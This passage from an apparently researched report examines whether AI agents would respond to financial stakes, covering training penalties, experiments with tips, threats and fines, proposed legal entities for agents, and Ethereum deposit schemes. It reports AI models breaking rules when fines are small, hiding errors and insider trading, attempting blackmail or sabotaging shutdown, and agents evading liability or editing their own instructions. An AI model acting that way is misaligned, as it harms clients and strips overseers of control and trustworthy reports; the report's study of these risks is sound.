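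The Brier score is particularly poor at exposing advisers who ignore small risks. An adviser who says 0% when the real chance is 1% adds only 0.01², or 0.0001, to her expected penalty. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong, but only after the disaster has happened.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. The typical expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the typical superforecaster's estimate. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate. Their records therefore give no reason to prefer one group's extinction estimate over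 the other's.

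## Would an AI system respond to a stake?

A good track record gives an AI system no reason to take extra care over a particular client's question. A stake of its own might give it one, but only if the system behaves differently when it could lose something. Developers already penalise wrong answers during training, and researchers have threatened, tipped and fined trained models to see how their behaviour changes.

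### Penalties during training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. The developer then trains it with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question, usually several times, and a program or another model grades each answer. An algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the developer stops adjusting the weights and releases the model.

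A low score in training only affects how the algorithm changes the model's weights. It takes nothing away from the model. If the released model wrongly tells a patient that he can take ibuprofen with warfarin, it faces no penalty in that conversation. Any care it takes comes from its training, just as a driver may slow down at junctions with no police car in sight because a strict instructor drilled her.

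Training can do some things better than fear can. The tax adviser did her check only if she had at least a 13% chance of paying for an error, whereas a grader with an answer key can penalise every wrong answer. Training can also correct honest mistakes, which a fine cannot. If one of the model's attempts gives the right dose, training makes the model more likely to give that dose next time.

But training covers only what the grader can recognise, and much advice is hard to grade. The model may also learn the wrong lesson. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, compare it to a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is fine. And a trained habit may not adjust to the stakes. A lawyer who learns that a contract is worth $5 million instead of $5,000 will probably read it again, but a model has no reason to unless its training happened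 to teach it to.

### When training rewards guessing

Training can also make a model less careful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking a hard exam. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a student should always guess. For a model that is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so training on such scores teaches the model to guess.

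A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs λ points and the model's chance of being right is c, answering is worthwhile when

c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is at least 50% sure. A ten-point penalty raises that threshold to 91%.

A developer can also ask a model to state its confidence, then grade that confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares the usual right-or-wrong reward with one that also subtracts a Brier penalty. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right and it states 30% confidence, its expected score is 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. If it states 90% confidence, its expected score is 0.30 − 0.57 = −0.27. The model still does best by giving its most likely answer, but overstating its confidence now lowers its expected score.

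Many models still sound more confident than they should. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make this worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), models answered questions from a prediction market, and the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy ranged from 12 to almost 40 percentage points. Only Claude Opus 4.5 forecast better than someone who always predicted a 40% chance, which was how often the events happened.

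The wording of an AI system's answer also gives a client little warning that the answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that about 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time. When a question left out something essential, such as which person or place it was about, the models that attempted an answer mentioned the gap or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 cases.

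### Tips, threats and accuracy

Some users offer chatbots money or threaten them in the hope of better answers, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that threats tend to work. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether tips and threats improve answers on five models, since superseded. They asked each model 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, repeating each question 25 times with every prompt. They compared an ordinary prompt with eight others, including offers of a $1,000 tip and a trillion-dollar tip, a threat to punch the model, and a warning that it would be shut down unless it got every answer right.

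Offering AI models tips or threatening them had no reliable effect on accuracy. Of the 80 comparisons with the ordinary prompt, 15 showed a statistically significant difference, including some declines. The shutdown warning, written as an email, made two models do worse on the engineering questions because they sometimes discussed the email instead of answering. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the only notable improvement, about ten percentage points, after reading a story about needing money for a mother's cancer treatment. Accuracy on single questions rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35, but nobody could have predicted which questions would improve or worsen.

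The experiment tested how models respond to being told about a stake, since no model would receive a trillion dollars. Most of the models did not reason at length before answering, which left little room for extra effort. By contrast, the Nairobi students who could win a large bonus spent longer on each question, but this helped them only a little.

A model that cannot find the right answer can still decline to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models that choice on three sets of questions, from school arithmetic to extremely hard academic problems. A right answer earned one point and declining earned nothing. The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points.

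The models almost never declined to answer, however large the penalty for a wrong answer, and their accuracy and stated confidence barely changed. On the hardest questions, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67%. If that confidence were accurate, answering with a ten-point penalty would lose an average of 2.63 points per question. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

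A deployer could withhold a model's answer when its stated confidence is too low. When Wang and colleagues did this for penalties of ten points or more, GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09. The model would still have done better by never answering, because it was often confident and wrong.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues for a closer link between confidence and behaviour. The two findings are compatible if a model is more willing to answer when it is more confident but does not require more confidence when mistakes have worse consequences. A stake is supposed to make an adviser require more confidence before answering.

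### Pain, fines and choices

Threats have more clearly affected which action a model chooses. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and told them to score as many points as possible. Each number earned that many points, but 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain". The researchers varied the intensity of the pain and ran each version 50 times. Every model always picked 3 when there was no pain.

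Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly picked 3 when the pain attached to it was mild and switched once it was severe enough. Each extra point of pain, on a scale from 1 to 10, cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of picking 3 by about 94%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. Keeling and colleagues do not treat this as a test of whether models can feel pain. The models had read many descriptions of people avoiding pain and could have imitated that behavior without feeling anything.

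Fines are closer to the stakes this report covers. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. An employee wanted toner cartridges, and a state regulation required an environmentally certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. In some versions, the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Breaking the rule would save $2,400 and, if "unlikely" means a 10% chance, cost an average of $240 in fines.

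The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | No fine mentioned | Small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

Each percentage comes from at most 25 runs, so chance may explain the small differences, but not the large falls for Gemma and Gemini. Gemini returned to 100% when the prompt described a likely fine of $7,200. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. But the prompt also revealed that enforcement was weak, so the models may have responded to that as much as to the fine.

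Other information in the prompt mattered just as much. When the prompt stated the regulation neutrally and mentioned the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in only 8% of runs, but it complied in 92% when the prompt added that another company had been fined. With the same neutral wording and small fine, adding an employee's urgent deadline lowered every model's compliance to 9% or less.

The company would have paid these fines, so the experiment tests how an AI system treats its deployer's stake. It suggests that a hospital should be careful about telling its AI system what a violation costs, because a plain rule may work better than a rule with a small penalty attached.

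Fines that reduce an agent's own score have had mixed results. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) had AI agents set prices in a simulated market and had the same model, prompted to act as a warden, impose fines to encourage competition. The fines had little effect on collusion, but they were generally only a few percent of profits, which might not deter a human seller either. The paper cites other recent research that found more improvement in a different kind of market.

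Punishment also failed to increase AI agents' contributions in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). In each of ten rounds, four players received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gained from a contribution but the contributor lost. When players could punish each other, people's final-round contributions rose by about 12 tokens, while AI agents' fell slightly. The agents did not retaliate when punished, and some immediately targeted the most generous player.

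Even an agent that tries to avoid a penalty may misjudge it. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a model playing an online merchant had instructions to lie only as much as the marketplace's tolerance for complaints allowed. It exceeded that limit, with a fabrication rate of 47% to 77%, and badly damaged its reputation. Penalties that grew with each excess complaint limited its lying better than a penalty that applied only after complaints crossed a threshold.

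*Law in Silico* (2025) found that simulated crime fell as the punishments in the prompt became harsher. But the model was playing human citizens, so the result may mostly show what it had learned about people.

### What an agent would need to care about

Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent can respond to the law without being conscious or respecting legal rules, as long as it knows about the penalty and the penalty makes its goals harder to achieve. They built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal consequences and watch real language models adapt. The simulation can persuade a sceptic that models sometimes respond, but measuring how reliably they respond takes repeated trials like those with the purchasing assistants.

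The argument that an AI system would respond to a stake is strongest for agents that pursue a goal over a long time. Suppose an agent manages a portfolio for a year and pays for its computing from a $10,000 balance. Losing $3,000 would leave it less able to do its job, so it has a reason to avoid the loss, provided the law lets it hold the money. A chatbot that answers one question about warfarin has no later project that the money would help, so taking $3,000 from an account in its name would not affect anything it was trying to do.

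The experiments suggest that a penalty is more likely to change an agent's choices than its knowledge. A fine gives a purchasing assistant a new reason to pick one supplier over another, but it does not help a model solve a physics problem. Declining to answer is also a choice, however, so this does not explain why models kept answering when they could have declined. A plausible reason is that their training rewarded guessing. If so, that training would have to change before a stake could make them more cautious.

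### Whether a chatbot can give its word

Butlin and Viebahn argue that a speaker can make assertions only if both its outputs have the function of describing the world and others can sanction the speaker. A model that has only learned to predict text does not meet the first condition. Further training for correctness may give its outputs that function, in which case the remaining obstacle is the lack of sanctions.

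The sanction Butlin and Viebahn have in mind can be a loss of credibility rather than a lawsuit. People keep track of how credible a speaker is and trust her less after she says something false. *Chatting with Bots* explains that, in their view, users can also track a chatbot's credibility, but losing it is not a sanction for the chatbot. A low score in training does not supply the missing sanction either, because the developer usually gives it before any client has asked a question.

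The argument depends on a disputed view of assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accounts that treat norms as essential to asserting from descriptive accounts. On a descriptive account, a chatbot that nobody can sanction could still make assertions if it met the account's conditions. *Chatting with Bots* proposes a middle position, in which chatbots are "proto-assertors".

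*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects to passing responsibility to the companies that own chatbots, because users cannot make sense of a conversation without treating the chatbot itself as the speaker. We must either broaden our idea of responsibility or say that chatbots do not really speak, and the article favours the first option.

The dispute matters less to a client in practice than it might seem. A good track record can justify relying on a chatbot's "95% certain", but she would be wrong to take that figure as a promise someone is accountable for.

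### A reason to hide mistakes

If an AI system did mind losing, it would also have a reason to hide its mistakes. Suppose an agent forfeits $1,000 for each error its clients learn about, and they discover 20% of the errors it hides. Admitting an error costs the agent $1,000, while hiding one costs $200 on average. An added penalty for hidden errors that are discovered would have to exceed $4,000 before admitting an error cost less than hiding it. The agent would then need more than $5,000 to cover the forfeit and the penalty.

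It would be cheaper to charge the agent less for errors it admits. If hiding an error costs the agent $200 on average and admitting one costs $190, the agent does better to admit it. This hardly weakens the deterrent, because the expected loss per error falls by only $10. But the right discount depends on what share of hidden errors clients discover, which is hard to know.

AI agents can already conceal wrongdoing with no money of their own at risk. Okamoto and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader. Under pressure from its manager to perform, it traded illegally on inside information and hid its reasoning when it reported back. Strong instructions against this made it less common but did not stop it. Arbel and colleagues cite other experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

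The purchasing assistants were much more open. Of 6,743 rule-breaking recommendations, 96% mentioned the regulation, so someone reading the explanations could have caught most of them. But the two models with the highest share of silent violations, Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, were among the four that broke the rule least often. Choosing a model because it rarely broke the rule would therefore not have guaranteed that it mentioned the regulation when it did. These agents had nothing of their own to lose by mentioning the regulation, and agents that had to pay the fine themselves might mention it less often.

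Arbel and colleagues expect agents that face liability to try to hide which of them was involved. An agent can copy itself far more easily than a person can steal an identity. The researchers imagine twins who do not care which of them is punished as long as the other goes free. Either twin would willingly confess to what the other had done, and a group of AI agents with a shared goal could do the same.

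Training creates a similar problem even if the system owns nothing. A grader that marks down every error it notices gives better marks to work whose errors it misses, so a model may learn to make its mistakes harder to see. A developer could reduce this incentive by giving partial credit for admitting an error, but too much credit would reward a model for making errors just to admit them. Deployers can also keep records that the agent cannot alter. If reviewers used them to catch 90% of hidden errors, concealment would cost the agent in the example $900 on average instead of $200, and an extra penalty of just over $111 for each hidden error caught would be enough to make it admit the error.

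## Legal entities through which AI agents could hold assets

A client can collect money from an AI agent that advised him badly only if he can find the agent again. Suppose an agent with $10,000 in an account persuades a man to move his pension into a worthless fund, and he finds out two years later. By then the developer may have replaced the model, the program that called it may no longer exist, and the $10,000 may be in the account of a copy that does the same work under another name. To collect, he needs the agent to have a persistent identity, a lasting link between its past conduct and whatever bears the consequences. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents will need shared technical systems for this, much as websites need HTTPS. Connecting an agent's actions to a person or company could build trust and discourage misuse.

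### Finding the agent that gave the advice

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. An agent has "thin" identity if the law can connect its actions to a person or company. It has "thick" identity if the law can also distinguish it from other agents, as a lasting unit with consistent goals.

Thin identity is enough when the agent's owner can pay and could have prevented the harm. But the owner may be abroad, dead or bankrupt, and even a careful owner cannot check every decision an agent makes. Arbel and colleagues compare the owner to a shop whose employee murders someone. The law can make the shop pay if it hired or supervised the employee carelessly, but it also punishes the employee, who could most easily have prevented the crime.

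Thick identity is much harder to establish. In one example, a user lets an AI system speed up her home internet. It starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and hands some of the work to small open-source models. One of these systems connects her to a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, the small models no longer exist, and nobody can say which system made the decision.

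No simple way of counting agents works. If the law treated all copies of a model as one agent, that agent would be liable for what happened in thousands of unrelated conversations. If it treated each conversation as a separate agent, an agent could escape a debt by starting a new conversation. A developer can also replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original remains.

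The right way to count copies depends partly on their goals. A copy that only aims to finish its own task has no reason to care whether another copy loses money, but it may not matter which copy pays if they share a goal. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and resisted more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies' survival, although the models may just have reacted to a more dramatic prompt.

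### Electronic persons and algorithmic corporations

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The same resolution suggested compensation funds, with a registration number to link each robot to its fund. A victim could have collected from the fund, but the money would have come from a manufacturer, owner or user. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018, and the Commission shelved the idea. By 2020 the Parliament itself was saying that AI systems have no legal personality.

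Arbel and colleagues propose giving legal status to a company instead of to the AI system. AI agents would run this "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and humans would own it and be listed in a public register. The A-corp could own property, make contracts and go to court, and the law would treat it as one party however many agents worked inside it.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and its agents could act for it only by signing with that key or with a more limited pass. The agent in charge might let one copy read documents but spend nothing, and let another spend up to $100. A bank or client could check any signature against the register in a fraction of a second.

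Suppose the pension agent had worked through an A-corp with $50,000. The client could identify the A-corp from the signature on the advice he received and sue it for his $30,000 loss. The A-corp could not argue that a junior copy had exceeded its instructions, because the law would recognise only the A-corp as an agent. Paying the judgment would leave the A-corp with $20,000. Its owners would lose part of their investment but normally none of their other money.

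This gives the A-corp thin identity, because the register names its owners. Arbel and colleagues claim that thick identity would follow without anyone having to study the agents' goals. Any agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and the A-corp holds both. The agent with the main key therefore has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. They imagine two copies of a model, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. The first could let the second research taxis to the airport but should not let it buy plane tickets. A-corps that shared their keys carelessly would waste their money and close, so the survivors would come to behave like single agents with consistent goals.

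Nobody has tested this prediction in a real market. Competition might also favour A-corps that give careless advice, because it rewards those that stay solvent, whether or not their advice is good. With a 10% chance of paying for an error, the tax adviser was $50 better off on average when she skipped her check. An A-corp that did the same on every return would have about $50,000 more than a careful competitor after 1,000 clients.

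### Bonds and capital requirements

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a registry with three levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes the agent a legally recognised object and offers legal protections, including limited liability as an incentive to register. Full registration also requires a surety bond and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read.

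With a surety bond, a bonding company promises to pay if someone fails to meet an obligation, then usually tries to recover the money from whoever bought the bond. A client with a $20,000 claim could collect from a large enough bond even if the agent's account was empty. Texas drillers bought bonds at prices that reflected their finances and safety records. A bond for an agent that began work last week would be harder to price. Werbach would run the bond through a smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically.

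Werbach expects registration to provide the information that insurers need, and thinks the system could sustain itself without government mandates. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would prefer an unregistered agent. They would eventually require agents that do business with the public to work through A-corps, and would penalise companies that deal with unregistered agents. Werbach also wants to build the registry on a blockchain, a shared record with no central keeper, while Arbel and colleagues think ordinary databases would suit a system meant to help governments identify people.

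An A-corp needs a human owner, but some agents may not have one anyone can find. Pearson and her co-author, the economist Tyler Cowen, call these agents "untethered". An agent's owner might release it on purpose, die while it is still running, live in North Korea, or hide behind an empty shell company. Pearson and Cowen ask whether such agents would behave better if they had to hold their own money. They describe the idea as an exploratory test, not a recommendation.

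An untethered agent would own its money and control it with a digital key, and courts could take the money to pay victims or fines. The risk of losing money could change the agent's behaviour only if it had a persistent identity, valued money highly and could not put its assets beyond the courts' reach. Pearson and Cowen expect most agents to value money at least a little, because even one that wanted only to read would need to buy computing power.

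Governments could enforce registration by forbidding companies to sell computing power to an unregistered agent, or by making anyone who dealt with it liable for what it did. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, whose work Pearson and Cowen draw on, compares such an agent to a ship that sails under no country's flag. Companies could presume it unlawful and refuse to serve it. Broughel points out in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* that the requirement would in practice fall on these companies, since there is nobody behind the agent to comply with it. A company that earned $50 a month from an agent but might owe $50,000 for its mistakes would have good reason to refuse lawful agents as well. An agent running on its own hardware would escape the requirement.

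Deciding how much money an agent must hold would also be difficult. If an agent registered with $20,000 and a flaw in its advice cost 500 clients $400 each, it would owe $200,000 and each client would get $40. A much higher requirement could push agents into countries with weaker rules. Unless somebody lent the agent the deposit, it would also have to earn the money by operating outside the system before it could register. Compulsory insurance would reduce the amount it needed, but the agent might abandon its identity after a large claim and start again with a clean record.

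### Argentina's automated companies

President Milei's proposal has gone further than the others. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that he submitted a bill in May. The bill gives people a larger role than he suggested in his later *Financial Times* article.

CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that, under Argentina's bill, an "automated company" could operate without employees but would need a human administrator to oversee it. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, cited supermarkets without cashiers as an existing example. The company would have to pay for damage caused by its AI systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, adds that the bill requires a human promoter with unlimited liability. Yonathan Arbel, one of the researchers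 behind the A-corp, told CNA that the bill could also specify a digital ID for AI agents.

Pessarini reports in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* that congressional committees were still discussing the bill in late September. Under the rules she describes, the company would pay for harm from its own capital, but courts could reach the personal assets of the people behind it if they had caused the harm intentionally. The lawyer Pablo Serdán told her that fault would be hard to prove when an algorithm had made the decision. The bill is based on an academic paper by the technology executive Emiliano Kargieman, which included insurance, a human committee with joint liability and an off switch, but the bill does not spell these out.

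The table compares the five proposals.

| Proposal | Who owns the money | Who controls it | What triggers a loss | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic person | The robot, or a fund linked to it | Left open | Damage the robot causes | The victim |
| A-corp | The A-corp, which humans own | AI agents with its keys | A court judgment | The victim |
| Werbach's full registration | The bonding company, until it pays | A smart contract | A valid claim on the bond | Whoever the bond protects |
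| Untethered agent with required capital | The agent | The agent | A court judgment or fine | The victim or the state |
| Argentina's automated company | The company | AI systems under a human administrator | Damage its AI systems cause | The victim |

Only the untethered agent would clearly lose money that no person had a share in. When an A-corp or an Argentine company pays a victim, its human investors lose money too, so they have a reason to choose careful AI agents even if the agents themselves do not respond to the threat of loss.

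### Whether the loss would reach the right target

Taking a legal entity's money may not affect the AI system that made the decision. Pearson and Cowen call this the incidence problem. An agent could use its registered identity for respectable work and do anything risky without it. It could also leak its signing key so that nobody could tell who had signed.

An agent could also limit its losses by dividing its money among many entities. An agent with $100,000 in one A-corp could lose all of it in a large lawsuit. If it puts $10,000 into each of ten A-corps and gives advice through only one of them, it risks only $10,000. Arbel and colleagues reply that each new entity would need registration and capital, and that dividing a business makes it harder to run. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Pearson and Cowen are not convinced, because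 an untethered agent may have no business to disrupt. Requiring at least $50,000 in capital for each A-corp would help, since the agent could then afford only two.

The threat to close an entity has the same weakness. Milei expects an AI agent that values its own survival to avoid bankruptcy. But bankruptcy ends the company, and an agent that cared about surviving might take what money it could and continue elsewhere. Pearson and Cowen also worry that repeated attempts to shut agents down would leave behind those best at evading it, much as antibiotics can leave behind resistant bacteria.

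People could also use AI-run entities to avoid liability, as Harari feared. A developer could put $500 into an A-corp that gives legal advice and keep the subscription fees, leaving almost nothing for a client with a $200,000 claim. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, who wants to ban businesses run by algorithms, has argued that they would be useful mostly for crime.

Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay personally if they give a company too little capital, mix its money with their own or use it to hide fraud. They want judges to do this more readily with A-corps. A developer would also remain liable for negligently building a harmful system. These remedies are useful to a client with $200,000 at stake, but someone who has lost $300 will not pay a lawyer to sue the owners. A capital or insurance requirement would protect that person better because it applies before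 anything goes wrong.

An agent could also use a person as a shield, for example by paying a man with no savings to open a bank account in his name. People harmed by the agent could sue him but would recover almost nothing, and a government could hardly prevent this by barring everyone with little money from having an account.

### Prices, power and changing goals

An agent might treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule, as the purchasing assistants that ignored a small, unlikely fine seemed to do. Such a price can work for purely financial losses if the agent pays for all the harm it causes, but an agent that pays for only one error in ten pays far too little. Money also cannot undo some harms. Pearson and Cowen give the example of an agent that publishes a client's psychiatric records, which no payment can make private again.

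*Law-Following AI* (2025) calls agents "AI henchmen" if they serve their users loyally but obey the law only when breaking it would not be worthwhile. It compares them to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. It proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that follow important laws even when a user tells them not to. The agents would need no property or rights of their own. Pearson and Cowen think a financial threat might be more reliable than training in cases that the training did not prepare an agent for. The two approaches could therefore work together, though compensating a client would still require a source of money.

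Agents that care most about money might end up with most of it, and with the power it brings. Pearson and Cowen worry about this more than about anything a fine might do to a single agent. They see some protection in repeated dealings, which reward honesty and are how people usually get rich. This is less reassuring when the agents are advisers, because clients often cannot tell good advice from bad, and an agent that flatters them could get rich as fast as one that serves them well.

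Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from AI will go to someone in any case, and that without A-corps they may go to a few technology companies. Governments could tax A-corps, or limit their size until they have a good record. In earlier work, Salib and Goldstein argue that an agent with no lawful way to pursue its goals would have more reason to act against people, so a right to own property might make it safer. Their argument concerns capable agents with goals of their own, not ordinary chatbots.

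A capable agent might also stop caring about money. Pearson and Cowen imagine one that rewrites its own instructions so that fines no longer influence it. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on your own computer, already keeps part of an agent's instructions in a file that the agent can edit. The default instructions are to tell the user about any such edit. But an agent that stopped caring about fines would still have to pay for computing power, and it might lose the money it needed for its other goals. The edit would help most if the agent expected to break the law only once.

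Courts would struggle with the cases even if agents responded as intended, because one agent and its copies can do far more in a day than human judges can examine. Pearson and Cowen conclude that AI systems would have to do much of the investigating and judging. People would then have to trust those systems, and could not hold them accountable either unless the systems also had something to lose.

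### State laws against AI personhood

Three American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The laws also cover animals and natural features such as rivers. They probably would not prevent an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI agents running it.

Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced, would bar AI systems from owning property or managing a company, which would rule out an A-corp. It would also void attempts to shift blame onto an AI system, so people and companies would remain liable. The bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first.

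Supporters of such bans want to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming an agent that has no money. Critics of the Ohio bill reply that it could leave some victims with nobody to sue. Suppose someone anonymously releases an agent that gives investment advice, and a woman loses $30,000 by following it. Even if the agent held $100,000 in Bitcoin, admitted its mistake and offered to obey the court, she could not sue it, because the law would not recognise it as a party. This problem is rare for now because most people get AI advice from a company they can name, but it would become more serious if agents like this one became common.

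A legislature could close the gap without making AI agents legal persons. Maritime law lets someone with a claim sue a ship, and a court can seize and sell the ship even if nobody knows who owns it. Rajagopalan sees this as a model for AI agents, although she also wants a human or a human-owned company to be responsible for each agent's actions. A court could take an untethered agent's money in the same way without deciding whether the agent had a right to own it. But if the money was in Bitcoin, the court would first have to obtain the private key.

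## Deposits that AI agents would forfeit for bad work

If an agent handed over money before it started work, a court would not have to find the agent's private key. Under several proposals, software would hold this deposit and return it only if the work was good enough. Programmers call the deposit a stake and its automatic forfeiture slashing.

### One job from deposit to verdict

Suppose a woman hires an AI agent to prepare her tax return for $400.

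1. The agent, or the operator who runs it, sends $10,000 to a smart contract. Neither can withdraw the money until the job is over.
2. The client pays her $400 into the same contract.
3. The agent prepares the return and submits it.
4. A judge whom both sides accepted beforehand decides whether the return is good enough. The judge could be the client, an accountant, another AI system or a program that runs a fixed test.
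5. If the judge approves, the contract pays the agent $400 and returns the $10,000. If not, it refunds the client and slashes the deposit.

The contract could destroy the forfeited money or pay it to the client. Paying her would compensate her for a bad return, but if she also judges the work, she would gain $10,000 by rejecting a good one.

The blockchain Ethereum already uses slashing to protect its records. The people who maintain those records deposit some of its currency and lose part of it if they sign two contradictory versions. The two signatures prove the offence, so nobody has to decide whether the signer was careless, but bad advice rarely leaves evidence like that.

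### What the Ethereum proposals cover

Developers have proposed two Ethereum standards for hiring AI agents. One, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), describes three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. The reputation registry records clients' feedback. In the validation registry, an agent can ask someone to check its work and record a score from 0 to 100. The checker might stake money and rerun the job, or rely on cryptographic proof of how the agent produced its answer.

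A later version, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, gives examples of jobs ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. But it leaves slashing to whoever builds a checking service, and it notes that fake clients can still inflate an agent's ratings. The agent's owner also chooses the checker, so the owner of a careless agent could pick a lenient one. Owners can transfer registrations too, so a buyer could acquire a good record without earning it. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a separate proposal, would add penalties that follow an agent from one blockchain to another.

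*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for paying an agent by the job. The client puts the fee in escrow, where the contract holds it until an evaluator decides. Once the agent has submitted its work, only the evaluator can approve or reject it. If the evaluator does neither before a deadline, the client gets a refund. Nobody can appeal. The client can be the evaluator, so she could read good advice, reject it and get her money back.

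ERC-8183 does not require the agent to deposit anything. An agent whose work the evaluator rejects loses only its fee, which is $400 for the tax return. Even if the evaluator caught every error, the tax adviser's $200 check would save the agent only 0.03 × $400, or $12, in lost fees. Developers can attach extra programs to a job, and one of these could collect a deposit from the agent. Crapis and colleagues suggest staking for high-value jobs, but as protection against a dishonest evaluator.

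### Registrations and reviews so far

ERC-8004's registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts 386,665 registered identities and 527,270 pieces of feedback on 26 blockchains. People can hire far fewer agents than these numbers suggest. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined three of the blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

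| Blockchain | Registrations with a valid file and a live service | Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated | Rated agents with no valid feedback from anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Base has about a tenth of the identities but 79% of the feedback, and it also has the most suspicious reviewers. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, a method that could wrongly flag strangers who used the same service. But more than 98% of the feedback on the three blockchains included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a client usually cannot tell whether a reviewer ever hired the agent. If a contract slashed deposits because of such reviews, competitors could ruin an agent with a few hundred fake clients.

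Independent checks were rarer still. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left out the validation registry because it did not yet contain meaningful data. ERC-8183 is still a draft. A team testing an evaluation service said on the *ERC-8183* forum that the service required no staking for now.

### The deposit that would pay for a check

The tax adviser's $200 check cuts the chance of a $50,000 error from 4% to 1%. When one error in five was detected, the check was worth making only if she stood to lose at least about $33,300 for a detected error. An AI agent that can buy the same check needs a deposit at least that large if a judge also detects one error in five. With the $10,000 deposit, the check would save the agent an average of $60 in forfeits, less than the $200 it costs, so the agent would do better to skip it.

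A careful agent still makes an error in 1% of returns, and the judge detects a fifth of them. Despite its care, the agent therefore loses an average of 0.01 × 0.2 × $33,300, or about $67, per return. It also cannot use the deposit for anything else until the judge rules. If that took a week, tying up $33,300 at 5% interest would cost $32. But a tax error may not come to light until an audit three years later, and tying up the money for that long would cost about $5,000, while the check is worth only $1,500 to the client.

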